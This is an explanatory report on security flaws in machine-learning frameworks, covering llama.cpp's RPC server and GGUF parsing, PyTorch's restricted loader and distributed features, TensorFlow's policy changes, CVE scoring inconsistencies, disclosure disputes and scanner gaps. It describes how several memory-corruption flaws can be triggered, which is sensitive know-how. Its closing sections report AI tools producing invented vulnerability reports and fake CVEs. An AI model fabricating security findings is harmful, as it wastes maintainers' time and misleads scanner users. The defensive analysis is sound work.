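The faulty code first appeared in build b7492 in December 2025. Tokarev and Itach reported it around April 2026, and the project closed their report about a month later without a fix. The code was still present in build b9445 on 1 June. Tokarev and Itach have published their own patches, and they advise operators not to use the option on a server that accepts untrusted requests until they confirm that their build includes a fix.

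### llama.cpp's RPC server

llama.cpp can also divide a model's work among several machines. One machine sends tensors and operations to an RPC (remote procedure call) server on another, which runs them on its own processor or GPU. This is close to giving the client direct access to the kernels. Someone has to start the RPC server deliberately, so people who run a model on a single computer normally don't have one.

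Averlon's *CVE-2026-34159* describes a flaw in the code that rebuilds a tensor from a message. The message identifies the block of memory that holds the tensor's data. The server should check that the tensor fits inside that block, but it skipped all such checks if the field identifying the block was 0. A client could then read and write memory throughout the server process. The server also gave clients real memory addresses during normal use, which defeated address randomisation. The flaw scored 9.8, and the developers fixed it in build b8492.

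A similar flaw, CVE-2026-137567, became public on 26 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which reproduces NVD's description, a client could ask the server to copy data to a tensor that had no elements and an address before the start of its block. The server then wrote outside the block, which could crash the server or let the client run code. The flaw affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658, and scores 9.3.

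In both cases a zero led the server to accept an address it should have rejected. The second flaw's description doesn't give a cause, but a plausible one is that an empty tensor passes the size check because it seems to need no memory. Checking the address separately from the size would avoid this. The second flaw first appears about 3,000 builds after the fix for CVE-2026-34159, so a later change probably introduced it.

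Both attacks require only a connection to the server's port, with no password. In *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, Rohlf (2025) considered this lack of authentication a bigger problem than the message parser, which was "mostly sane", and also pointed to the lack of a sandbox to contain an attack. The server identified blocks by raw memory address. Rohlf proposed using random numbers instead, but noted that other fields still leaked addresses.

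Rohlf also wrote a fuzzer for the server, because llama.cpp's existing fuzzers did not cover it. It quickly found crashes from commands sent in the wrong order and from messages that declared enormous lengths. Rohlf and the maintainers agreed that nobody should expose the server on a public network until they had done substantial work on its design. The two later CVEs support that advice. Upgrading to b12658 fixes the known errors but does not add a password.

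### PyTorch's distributed features

PyTorch can train one model on many machines, which exchange data through its `torch.distributed` package. According to the security policy that came with PyTorch 2.6.0, these features are for internal communication only and are not built for untrusted networks. They don't check who is connecting, they send messages unencrypted, and they accept connections from anywhere.

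They also run the work they receive without checking it. The policy warns that anyone on the same network can therefore run arbitrary code with the permissions of the person who started the program. An attacker who can reach one of these ports does not need to exploit a memory error.

The network has to protect the package. An outsider can't reach it on a private network that only the training machines can use. If an operator runs the same code with its ports open to the internet, or on a network shared with untrusted users, anyone who can connect may be able to take over the training job.

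### Evidence of attacks

Public records contain little evidence that attackers have used these flaws. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that listed no exploitation on 24 November 2025, four days after publication. MITRE's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026) has the same result for the follow-up flaw on 24 June 2026. Both assessments list the possible technical impact as total and an attack as hard to automate.

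Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65918* lists an EPSS score of 0.003 for the GIF flaw, which means an estimated chance of about 0.3% that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. ThreatRoundup found no public exploit for CVE-2026-137567, and the flaw was not on CISA's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. ThreatRoundup's record dates from the day the flaw became public, so it provides almost no information about what happened afterwards.

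Researchers have provided the clearest demonstrations, and the Triton attacks at Pwn2Own went furthest. It is harder to establish how many servers were exposed, because a scan that finds a server may not reveal whether prompt embeddings or idle unloading are turned on. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers on the internet. Ollama is a different product, but the count suggests that many people put model servers where strangers can reach them.

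## When a crash counts as a vulnerability

Anyone who can run Python can crash PyTorch or TensorFlow by passing an operator an argument that its native code fails to check. The missing check is a bug, but framework maintainers, researchers and CVE database operators disagree about when it is also a vulnerability.

### The trust-boundary argument

The maintainers' case against treating these crashes as vulnerabilities has three steps:

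1. Anyone who can call the function can already run code in the same process.
2. Bad arguments therefore cross no trust boundary, because they come from someone who already controls the program.
3. The crash is therefore an ordinary bug. The caller broke one of the function's preconditions (the conditions its arguments must meet) and gained nothing by it.

TensorFlow's security policy, *Using TensorFlow Securely*, applies similar reasoning to eager mode, the default, in which each operator runs as soon as Python calls it. Eager mode skips any checks in the functions that compute tensor shapes in advance. The policy rates the risk as low because an attacker would need to control the model, which is "already equivalent to code execution".

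A service may pass on values from its users, who can then choose an argument without being able to run code, unlike someone at a Python prompt. For example, vLLM's clients could choose the positions in a sparse tensor. Christou and colleagues note that whether end users can trigger an operator's bug depends on how the application handles their input.

Maintainers can reply that the service let the values reach the framework and should check them itself. CVE-2025-62164 is consistent with this reply because it was issued for vLLM, even though PyTorch had stopped checking sparse tensors when loading them.

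That reply depends on the service's developers knowing which functions their users' values will reach, but wrappers can hide this. A developer who calls `unpack_sequence` doesn't call the underlying native padding function by name, and a company may buy a product without knowing that it contains PyTorch. The Vulners search page for GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch is Vulnerable to Memory Consumption through pad_packed_sequence Function* (2025) links to IBM bulletins from March 2026, including one for the Visual Inspection component of IBM's Maximo suite.

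Maintainers can answer that a wrapper's author knows where its data comes from, while a library's developers do not. The wrapper's author still has to learn about the flaw, and a CVE for the library helps with that, but it can also cause false alarms. In the title of its bulletin, IBM attributes the component's vulnerability to the use of PyTorch 2.6.0. That doesn't show that the component ever calls `pad_packed_sequence`, and software for inspecting images has little obvious need to unpack sequences.

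Callers can't know every precondition, which is a problem for the last step of the argument, that the caller is at fault for breaking one. Extracting constraints for GPU-Fuzz took a month, and no ordinary developer will do that before calling a function. Python programmers also expect a bad index to raise an exception, not to corrupt memory.

Maintainers can accept all this and still call the missing check a bug rather than a vulnerability. If every undocumented precondition counted as a vulnerability, almost any crash would too, and users would find it harder to pick out the flaws that threaten them.

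The maintainers' reasoning is convincing for arguments that normally come from the program's own code, such as the memory address passed to `caching_allocator_delete`. It is much weaker for indices, lengths and sparse positions, which programs often receive from outsiders or compute from their data. One operator can take both kinds of argument, so it makes more sense to judge each argument separately than the operator as a whole.

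### PyTorch's policy

In version 1.13.1, PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues* was seven lines long. It invited reports and linked to a Facebook page for the disclosure rules, the rewards and a list of things not to report. It didn't describe which uses of PyTorch were meant to be safe.

By version 2.6.0, the policy had grown to 87 lines and included a section on using PyTorch securely. It contains the sentence "Pytorch models are programs" and covers untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy and distributed features. PyTorch states that none of these topics "are considered vulnerabilities of Pytorch".

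Read literally, the policy would exclude a memory error triggered by a malicious image, because untrusted inputs are one of the topics. The developers probably didn't mean that, since the same section tells users to install security patches to protect against malicious inputs. The policy doesn't directly address a harmless program that passes a bad argument to an operator.

The PyTorch 2.6.0 policy was clearer about the restricted loader. It called `weights_only=True` "secure to our knowledge", although with a much larger attack surface than safetensors, and told users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with `weights_only=False`. This placed a trust boundary between the file and the loader, so a file that got past the restrictions would break a stated expectation. The report behind CVE-2025-32434, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, begins by pointing out that PyTorch's documentation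 described `weights_only=True` as safe.

PyTorch has since revised the policy. The October 2025 change added the restricted loader's limitations to both the documentation and the policy file, `SECURITY.md`.

Memory corruption in the restricted loader can still count as a vulnerability. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the advisory on one such defect, CVE-2026-24747, came three months after the revision. If Cherny's rejected report described the same defect, the people handling the two reports applied different standards.

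### How TensorFlow changed its rule

An earlier version of TensorFlow's policy also described models as programs, but it counted many more memory errors as vulnerabilities. The test was whether an operator behaved according to its specification. A `FileWriter` operator is expected to write a file, but if `MatMul`, which multiplies matrices, lets someone run arbitrary code, that is a vulnerability. In general, any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way" counted as a vulnerability.

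A model can use the `tf.tile` operator, which repeats a tensor, to request more memory than the machine has. If TensorFlow reported an error and exited cleanly, that was correct behavior and not a vulnerability in TensorFlow, although a service that wasn't prepared for the error might itself be vulnerable.

Under TensorFlow's current policy, memory corruption in an operator can count as a vulnerability "only if [it is] reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". TensorFlow asks anyone reporting such a flaw to demonstrate an exploit against a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. More generally, it recognises vulnerabilities only in situations that the policy describes as safe.

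TensorFlow changed the wording of its policy sometime between November 2019 and May 2024, the dates of two copies that contain the old and new wording, respectively.

Under the old rule, a script that passed row index −1 to ScatterNd and caused a write before the start of the output was enough to show a vulnerability. Under the new rule, the reporter also has to find an ordinary model that computes its indices from a user's data, make it produce −1, and exploit the resulting write.

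The new rule filters out many harmless crashes, but it can also exclude dangerous ones, because exploiting a memory error takes far more work than finding it. Even the evidence for IvySyn's most dangerous crashes would not have met the rule, because the researchers built no attacks.

The two projects' policies now compare as follows:

| Situation | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted model runs harmful code | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |
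| A script passes a bad argument and an operator corrupts memory | Not directly addressed | Counts only if someone can exploit it through a benign production model |
| A malicious checkpoint attacks the program that loads it | Can count if the program uses the restricted loader | Not a vulnerability |
| A malicious image corrupts memory | Unclear; users should validate inputs and install patches | Can count for PNG, BMP and GIF; users should sandbox most other formats |
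| Someone on the network sends work to the distributed features | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

The entries on distributed features agree because PyTorch's warning follows TensorFlow's older one almost word for word.

### Why CVE counts cannot rank the frameworks

Christou and colleagues counted more than 280 CVEs for memory-safety issues in TensorFlow in 2021 and 2022. For PyTorch, the tracking site stack.watch lists one CVE in 2022, none in 2023, three in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The 2022 CVE involves unsafe use of Python's `eval` function, not a memory error. The two projects were not recording the same things, so the difference in counts does not mean that PyTorch was hundreds of times safer.

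TensorFlow's old rule made a CVE likely for any unclean exit, which would explain why more than half of the CVEs from IvySyn were for deliberate aborts. IvySyn found the same kinds of failure in PyTorch, but the `eval` flaw is stack.watch's only PyTorch entry for 2022 and 2023, so most or all of the PyTorch crashes probably never received a CVE. IvySyn's findings therefore raised TensorFlow's CVE count far more than PyTorch's.

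In April 2024, someone reported to huntr, a bug-bounty platform for AI software, that an oversized argument to TensorFlow's `max_pool3d` caused an arithmetic fault. The report has the status "informative" under a narrower rule, whereas the old policy would have counted an unclean exit as a vulnerability.

The totals also depend on who is counting:

- For TensorFlow, vuln.today lists 371 CVEs, while *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a page on another tracking site, lists 432 since 2019.
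- For PyTorch, Debian lists 25 CVEs with 2025 numbers. Nine of these are missing from stack.watch's 16, including CVE-2025-2998 and the three numbers after it.
- The security company Corgea shows 45 advisories for PyTorch, but they cover only 32 CVEs, because 13 appear twice. One of the 32 has been withdrawn.

In November 2026, stack.watch counted four CVEs for that year across all PyTorch products, including torchvision and the model server TorchServe. By early December, Debian listed 11 CVEs with 2026 numbers, including one for TorchServe. Eight of the 11 have consecutive numbers and involve files or models that can run code or access other files, through flaws such as unsafe deserialisation and command injection. Only one of the 11, CVE-2026-24747, is described as memory corruption.

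The 2025 list is just as mixed. It includes a Python name error, a syntax error, and several functions that return wrong results. The rise from three CVEs in 2024 to 25 in 2025 therefore reflects what people reported more than it reflects PyTorch's memory safety. To compare the frameworks fairly, researchers would have to test both with the same tools and effort and apply one definition of a vulnerability to the results.

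### CVEs from outside the project

A project's security policy doesn't stop other organisations from assigning CVEs to its software. VulDB, for example, is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that assigns CVEs to flaws in products it doesn't develop. Its descriptions follow a template in which a flaw is described as "problematic" or "critical". This template appears in 11 of Debian's 25 entries for 2025.

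An outside CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can record a flaw that a vendor has wrongly dismissed, and other organisations can publish flaws over a vendor's objection. Zero Day Initiative (2025), which buys and publishes vulnerability reports, did so for a flaw in how Hugging Face Transformers reads checkpoints. A bounty programme had ruled the report out of scope, and the vendor had closed it as "informative".

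The disadvantage is that an outside CNA may know less about how people use the software. Debian's text for CVE-2025-2953, a crash in one of PyTorch's pooling functions, reads "The real existence of this vulnerability is still doubted". Chainguard's record of the same flaw, CGA-42h9-pcw6-77f2, links to VulDB's entries and to the part of PyTorch's policy that covers untrusted models.

Debian has the same sentence for CVE-2025-3730, the denial of service in `ctc_loss`. But that description also names a patch and recommends applying it, so the crash was evidently real and the doubt must be about whether it counts as a vulnerability. The VulDB description of CVE-2025-2998 has no such warning, although PyTorch's policy applies to it equally.

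#### CVE-2024-7804: a withdrawn vulnerability

huntr also assigns CVEs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) shows that it published this one on 20 March 2025 with a score of 9.8. The CVE described how an attacker could run code on the main machine of a distributed PyTorch job by sending it a serialised Python function.

huntr rejected the CVE 12 days later. The reason, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), is that "it describes known functionality of PyTorch". Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same reason. PyTorch's policy had already warned that the distributed features run whatever work they receive.

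CVE-2024-7804 was the second CVE for this feature that huntr published and later withdrew. huntr published the first, which was very similar, in June 2024 and withdrew it that October (NVD, *CVE-2024-5480*, 2024), five months before publishing CVE-2024-7804.

The feature is still unsafe to expose, and because the advisory was withdrawn, operators shouldn't expect a patch. Some databases still carry the old rating. Corgea labels the advisory as withdrawn but rates it critical, at 9.8, while OpenCVE now shows 2.6.

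### CVE-2025-2998: "critical", but scored 4.8

The description of this packed-sequence flaw calls it "critical". OSV lists a medium score of 4.8 under CVSS 4.0 and names VulDB as the CNA. OpenCVE also lists 4.3 under CVSS 2.0 and 5.3 under CVSS 3.1. CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 reserve "critical" for scores of 9.0 or more, so the description's "critical" is VulDB's own label.

The CVSS 3.1 score assumes an easy local attack that needs low privileges and no action by another user, with low effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each answer has a fixed weight. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable program, the calculation is:

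impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) ≈ 3.37

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83

The sum is about 5.21, which CVSS rounds up to 5.3. The four weights after 8.22 are for a local attack, low difficulty, low privileges and no user action.

If a service lets anyone on the internet supply the lengths, the weight for the attack vector rises from 0.55 to 0.85 and the weight for privileges from 0.62 to 0.85, so the same faulty code scores 7.3. It would score 9.8 if the attacker could also cause severe harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

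Cybersecurity Help's *Buffer overflow in PyTorch* (2025) gives the attack vector as "Remote access", but its CVSS data gives it as local. Both can be right, because the page describes a remote attacker who tricks a victim into passing on malicious input, and CVSS treats many such attacks as local. The page also lists no public exploit, while VulDB's description mentions one.

GitLab's advisory has "Memory Consumption" in its title, but its text describes memory corruption. The title is probably a mistake. The GitHub Advisory Database has the same title, so one database may have copied it from the other. Someone who read only the title would expect a denial of service and might give the flaw a lower priority.

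Severity scores depend partly on whether an attack is assumed to be remote or local. vuln.today lists several TensorFlow denial-of-service flaws from September 2022 at 7.5, as remote attacks that need no login. PyTorch's `ctc_loss` flaw is also a denial of service, but it scores 3.3 as a local attack. Scores for the same flaw can also vary widely between sources. CVE-2026-4538, the unsafe loading of .pt2 files, is scored 1.9 in OSV, 5.3 on stack.watch and 7.8 in Corgea's list.

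### CVE-2025-46152: a wrong answer classed as a memory error

PyTorch's `bitwise_right_shift` shifts an integer's bits to the right by a given number of places. The vulnerability record *CVE-2025-46152* (2025) describes incorrect output for certain "out-of-bounds values" of that number, but doesn't mention any access outside a tensor's memory.

The likely problem is a shift by more places than the integer has bits. Shifting the 32-bit integer 1,024 right by 40 places should give 0, because all of its original bits are shifted out. But C++ doesn't define the result of such a shift, and many processors use only the lowest five bits of the shift amount, which turns 40 into 8 and gives 4. The result is wrong, but the program can still read and write only the memory it should.

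The record nevertheless classifies the flaw as CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write, perhaps because someone took "out-of-bounds" to refer to memory. The record's title, which the site attributes to a language model, calls the flaw an "Out-of-bounds Write in bitwise_right_shift". stack.watch labels it "Memory Corruption".

The score of 5.3 is for a network attack with a small effect on availability and none on integrity. That doesn't fit either reading of the flaw, because a wrong result would affect integrity if anything, and so would an out-of-bounds write. A search for out-of-bounds writes by CWE number would wrongly include this flaw.

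## How flaws are reported, fixed and distributed

Users stay exposed to a vulnerability until they run a fixed version of the framework. Someone has to report the flaw, and the developers have to reproduce it, merge a fix and release a version that includes the fix. An advisory or CVE record then lists the affected versions. Linux distributions and other products that ship their own copy of the framework have to update that copy too. These steps can happen in a different order, and some never happen.

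### Coordinated, public and silent disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a reporter tells the developers privately and withholds the details until there is a fix or a deadline passes. Archibald reported the early GGUF flaws this way in January 2024, and the details became public by 26 March, about two months after the patches. Some reporters allow more time. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists another llama.cpp flaw. The developers learned of it on 22 May 2026, with a deadline of 19 September, 120 days later. The entry names the researcher and gives a severity of 8.1 but doesn't describe the faulty code.

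The six GGUF findings on the oss-security mailing list are an example of public disclosure, in which attackers, users and developers learn about a flaw at the same time.

In silent disclosure, developers release a fix without telling users that it closes a security hole. PyTorch did this for a time with CVE-2025-32434, the TorchScript route around the restricted loader. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw at the end of January 2025, but the advisory didn't follow until April. The delay gave users time to upgrade before the flaw became widely known, but it helped only those who had some other reason to upgrade. Because PyTorch is open source, the fix was also public, and its title named the path that it closed. Anyone who followed PyTorch's changes could have worked out the problem before most users heard of it.

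The table compares four cases.

| Case | First report | Fix | Advisory or CVE | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed sequences (CVE-2025-2998 and CVE-2025-2999) | Public issue, by April 2025 | 2.9.1 or earlier | By April 2025 | Unfixed in Debian stable, December 2026 |
| CVE-2025-32434 | No public date | 2.6.0, late January 2025 | April 2025 | Fixed in Debian stable, unfixed in the release before it |
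| CVE-2026-24747 | Public issue, September 2025, of disputed relevance | 2.10.0, by 27 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | Unfixed in Debian stable, December 2026 |
| Cyera's ten llama.cpp flaws | Private reports, July 2025 to about April 2026 | Five unpatched on 1 June 2026 | August 2026 | No fixed build named for the server flaws |

Unlike CVE-2025-32434, the packed-sequence flaws probably became public before users could install a fix. Their CVE descriptions mentioned a public exploit and named version 2.6.0, which was probably still the newest release at the time.

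### The search for CVE-2026-24747's patch

CVE-2026-24747 is the memory-corruption flaw in the restricted loader. GitHub reserved the number on 26 January 2026 and published the record the next day, about an hour after the advisory. The record links to the advisory, PyTorch issue 163105, a commit and the 2.10.0 release. Users who can upgrade need only the release, but a distribution that wants to fix an older version needs the commit, which contains the changed code.

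The link to the commit is malformed because it contains the number 163122 but lacks the part of the address that points to a pull request. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24747* labels it "Broken Link". GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so 163122 probably came soon after issue 163105, which dates from September 2025.

On 30 January, Alexander Lent commented in Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24747 pytorch* (2026) that the listed patch seemed unrelated and that it was unclear whether it fixed the flaw. On 16 February, in Red Hat's Fedora bug report, *CVE-2026-24747 python-torch* (2026), Lent wrote that the issue number also seemed unrelated and linked to a different commit, 0e2459f, as the real patch. Debian lists another commit, 167ad09, as the fix.

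The disagreement between Lent and Debian has at least two plausible explanations. The two commits could be the same change on different branches, since copying a commit to another branch gives it a new identifier. Or each commit could fix one of the flaw's two defects, in which case a packager who copied only one commit would leave the other defect in place. Determining which explanation is correct requires reading both commits.

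Lent's doubt about the issue also makes it unclear when the flaw became public. If issue 163105 describes this flaw, it was public for four months before the advisory; otherwise, it may have been private until January. The question is open because Debian still links to the issue and Exploit Intel labels it as containing an exploit.

### "Minor" in Debian, "real" in Fedora

Debian decided not to issue a security advisory for CVE-2026-24747 in its stable releases, citing "Minor issue". Its development branch got the fix by moving to PyTorch 2.12.0, while the stable release stayed on 2.6.0.

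Lent took the opposite view, writing that "any vulns in weights_only=True are real security issues for our users" because the function is supposed to be safe. Lent's view better describes the danger to someone who relies on the restricted loader, which PyTorch's documentation had recommended for years. Debian's "minor" label makes more sense as a decision about its security team's time, since few people are likely to load strangers' checkpoints with Debian's PyTorch package, and adapting a fix to an old version takes work. But a user may read the label as a judgement of how serious the flaw is.

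In early December 2026, Debian listed 39 PyTorch CVEs. Debian's stable package was vulnerable to 34 of them, all marked as not warranting an advisory. Debian's development branch already had fixes for 16 of the 34, including both packed-sequence flaws, but not for the other 18.

Despite Lent's comment, Fedora's bug report was still open on 6 May 2026. An automatic message that day warned that Fedora 42 would reach the end of its life a week later and that the report would then close. It included an apology for the missing fix. At about the same time, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* page still listed two releases as "Needs evaluation".

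Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" and fixed one container image in OpenShift AI, its platform for running models. The image's build number looks like a timestamp for 29 May 2026, four months after the advisory. Red Hat also lists three training images as unaffected, although their names suggest they contain PyTorch 2.4, 2.5 and 2.8, all older than the first fixed version. The CVE record gives no reason for listing them as unaffected.

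### Backports and pinned versions

TensorFlow's developers planned to backport the fix for the ScatterNd flaw, which means adapting it to older versions. But PyTorch's advisories for the two loader flaws each list a single fixed version.

In May 2025, a user who could not leave PyTorch 2.1.2 asked about backporting `torch.load` fixes in the developer forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*. The user had applied ten pull requests from the 2.6.0 release notes to the old code, then got a series of errors in the saving and loading tests. At least one of the ten concerned the new default for `weights_only`. None was the change that stops `torch.load` from passing a TorchScript file to `torch.jit.load`, so the user could have resolved every error and still been vulnerable.

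A PyTorch developer replied that a backport probably made no sense for such an old version. The developer added that the CVE mattered only to people who loaded untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general". Declining to maintain a version from December 2023 is reasonable for a project that changes as fast as PyTorch. The second argument is weaker, because people turned on `weights_only=True` to protect themselves from files they did not fully trust.

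Many users can't upgrade because their project pins PyTorch, which means its list of dependencies requires one exact version, such as `torch==2.1.2`. Developers pin PyTorch because compiled extensions and GPU libraries may work with only one version, and because an upgrade can change a model's results. The installer then installs the old version even when a fixed one exists.

A library's pin also restricts the applications that depend on it. If a library pins PyTorch 2.5.1, the application's developers generally have to either wait for the library's maintainers to change the pin, replace the library, or override the pin, which may break the library. Moving to a new pinned version also doesn't protect users from flaws found in that version later. A project that moved from 2.5.1 to exactly 2.6.0 because of CVE-2025-32434 would still be exposed to CVE-2026-24747.

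### Cyera's dispute with llama.cpp

Tokarev and Itach, the Cyera researchers, say they could not complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers. They sent their first private report, about an overflow in the function that prepares batches of input, on 13 July 2025. The maintainers closed it on 5 January 2026 without a fix. The researchers sent reports about the project's sample Android app on 7 January, and the maintainers closed them the same day. The maintainers later closed the report on the server's use-after-free too.

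The researchers had meanwhile asked MITRE for CVE numbers in October 2025. MITRE issued request numbers but assigned no CVEs, despite months of follow-up. GitHub assigns CVEs to a project's advisories when its maintainers ask for them, so the closed reports were not going to get numbers from GitHub either. VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVEs, reserved ten numbers in early May 2026. The records for the two server flaws became public on 6 August, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) and Lutra Security's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026).

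The maintainers' side must be inferred mostly from the project's history and security policy. The Android reports are the easiest to understand because llama.cpp's developers had replaced the sample's native code on 17 December, three weeks before the reports arrived, so the faulty version was no longer in the project. Apps that had copied it were still exposed. Tokarev and Itach also consider the replacement only a partial fix because its C++ code still shares pointers between threads without a lock.

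The batch function takes its sizes from the program that calls it, so the maintainers may have seen the overflow as a caller's mistake. In early 2026, the policy listed most of the server's code as covered, but it also said not to use llama-server on an untrusted network and that nothing described in that part of the policy counted as a vulnerability. A maintainer could use the second passage to reject almost any report of a remote attack on the server. It is unknown whether anyone did so here. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* cites the narrow timing an attack requires as a different limit on the danger.

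Five of the ten flaws were unpatched on 1 June 2026, in build b9445. Build b8487 fixed one of the others, an out-of-bounds read in the code that restores saved sessions (OSV, *llama.cpp b4882-b8487 Out-of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure*). The CVE records for the two server flaws list no fixed build, and Fedora opened a tracking bug for one of them on 12 August (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-43631 llama-cpp*, 2026). More than 3,000 builds have followed b9445, so the developers may have repaired the remaining flaws since, but an operator would have to check the source code to be sure.

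Other reporters have had mixed experiences with the project:

- Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) concerns an out-of-bounds write in the server, CVE-2026-21869, which became public in January with no fix available.
- A report about the RPC server, CVE-2026-78147, met a simpler end. GitHub closed the issue automatically because nobody had touched it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026).
- The description in Debian's *CVE-2026-18581*, about a crash in the template parser, says the project "has not responded yet".
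- For CVE-2026-137567, the RPC flaw from November, the developers released build b12658 on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck published the details, as Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported.

Private reporting to llama.cpp may no longer be possible at all. In July, Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, described filing a flaw as a public issue because the project's security instructions requested it. This fits the policy from early 2026, which excluded the web interface and sent such problems to the public tracker. But an undated bug report, *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation*, quotes the project as saying that it has disabled private disclosure, ignores emails and wants patches submitted as public pull requests. The report's author planned to use the bounty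 platform huntr instead. If the quotation is accurate, a researcher who wants to give the developers advance notice now needs an intermediary.

### Why flaws without CVEs escape scanners

Companies often rely on scanners to find vulnerable software. Most of these tools compare the installed packages and versions with databases of known flaws, rather than looking for errors in the code. They therefore give no warning about a flaw that has no database entry.

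Cybersecurity Help's *Denial of service in llama.cpp* (2025) describes an out-of-bounds read that occurs when llama.cpp loads a GGUF file. A patch exists, but the CVE number is listed as "N/A", so a scanner that uses only CVE data would never report the flaw. Cyera's batch overflow also had no CVE number for more than nine months, until VulnCheck reserved the numbers. Even after a number is reserved, a scanner has no data to compare until someone publishes the record.

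A scanner can miss a flaw if the advisory gives the wrong package name. OSV's copy of GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-24747 lists the affected package as `pytorch`, versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2, but PyTorch's package on Python's public package index is called `torch`. A scanner that compared names literally would find no match on a machine running the vulnerable version 2.9.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) covers the same flaw under `torch`. Its publication time matches NVD's to the second and was probably copied, so it doesn't show when scanners could first use the entry.

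Affected versions are also hard to identify for llama.cpp, which has released thousands of numbered builds. The records for the server flaws give the affected range as b7492 "through the latest b9060". A scanner that treated b9060 as the upper limit would report b9445 as unaffected, although Tokarev and Itach found both flaws in that build. Other records identify a version only by its commit, such as bec4772f6 for CVE-2026-78147. Commit identifiers have no numerical order, so a scanner needs the project's full history to determine whether a build is older or newer than the one listed.

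Distributions can add their own version numbers. Debian's *CVE-2026-52131* describes a crash when reading GGUF files in "b5693 and before", but Debian's packages are numbered 0.9.0 and 1.0.0. Debian lists both versions as "undetermined".

### AI-assisted reports

llama.cpp's policy offers the most direct evidence of how AI-assisted reports have affected these projects. An earlier version, packaged with build b7593, permitted people to find flaws and write reports with AI if they disclosed how they had used it and reviewed the result thoroughly. On 11 January 2026, the project merged a change that ngxson (2026), in *security*, described as narrowing "the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". By build b8064, the policy refused reports written exclusively by AI and required a working proof of concept. It also excluded denial-of-service bugs in the server.

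Rules like these suggest that the maintainers were receiving too many weak reports, but the policy gives no numbers. Maintainers also face pressure from multiple findings in the same code. The undated report about oversized tensors lists three other findings in or near the same part of the GGUF code, including the bypass of an earlier overflow fix. Its author found the crash by changing random bytes in a small file 500 times, which needs no AI, so several findings in the same parser aren't proof of a flood of AI reports.

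The evidence from other open-source projects is much clearer. Stanley's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote a day later that their processes were "bursting at the seams" even with a 90-day limit on secrecy. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported that an Open Source Security Foundation working group was preparing guidance and policy templates for maintainers.

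The quality of AI reports seems to have improved during the year. In July, ISRG, the non-profit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, wrote in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI reports were mostly worthless in 2025, while those in 2026 usually contain a real bug but often get its severity or exploitability wrong. Reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, improved in a similar way. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), curl's lead developer, Stenberg, recounts ending the project's bug bounty on 1 February because of invented flaws. Reports later returned in large numbers and were mostly accurate about the code, but still unreliable about whether a bug mattered for security.

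Better reports can take more of a maintainer's time, because a plausible bug takes longer to check than an invented function. Stenberg estimates that this work takes hours to days per report, while the fix itself is usually quick. The problem is likely to be severe for tensor operators. An AI tool can detect that a kernel doesn't check an index, but deciding whether an outsider controls that index, which maintainers and researchers already dispute, requires knowing how other programs use the operator.

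Some developers think the case for secrecy has weakened too. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that attackers can find the same flaws with their own AI models, so a private report no longer gives developers much of a head start. Valsorda, who used to lead the Go security team, now sees the bottleneck as working out which findings are real. The argument is strongest for simple errors, such as an unchecked length in a parser. It is less convincing for flaws like the server's use-after-free, which depends on the timing of two threads, although the tools are improving quickly.

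Fictional flaws also reach the public databases. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still entered the US government's database, and one of them had the maximum severity score of 10. A scanner that relies on the database would warn its users about such flaws and miss the real ones that never received a CVE number.

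## Limiting the damage

An update removes only the flaws that someone has found and fixed, and many users get updates late or not at all. Other defences stop a bad value before it causes an invalid memory access, or limit what an attacker can do afterwards.

### Checks before the kernel runs

Checking a shape or length once per call adds almost no overhead, but the check covers only the conditions the developer thought of, and its own arithmetic has to be right.

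*KernelArmor*, the NVIDIA paper on proving CUDA code safe, describes a pooling kernel that computes `b * C + c` with 32-bit integers and then converts the result to 64 bits. If b is 65,536 and C is 32,768, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, so it overflows before the conversion. Converting b to 64 bits first would prevent the overflow. Integer overflow was the main finding in 311 of the 582 implementations with potential problems.

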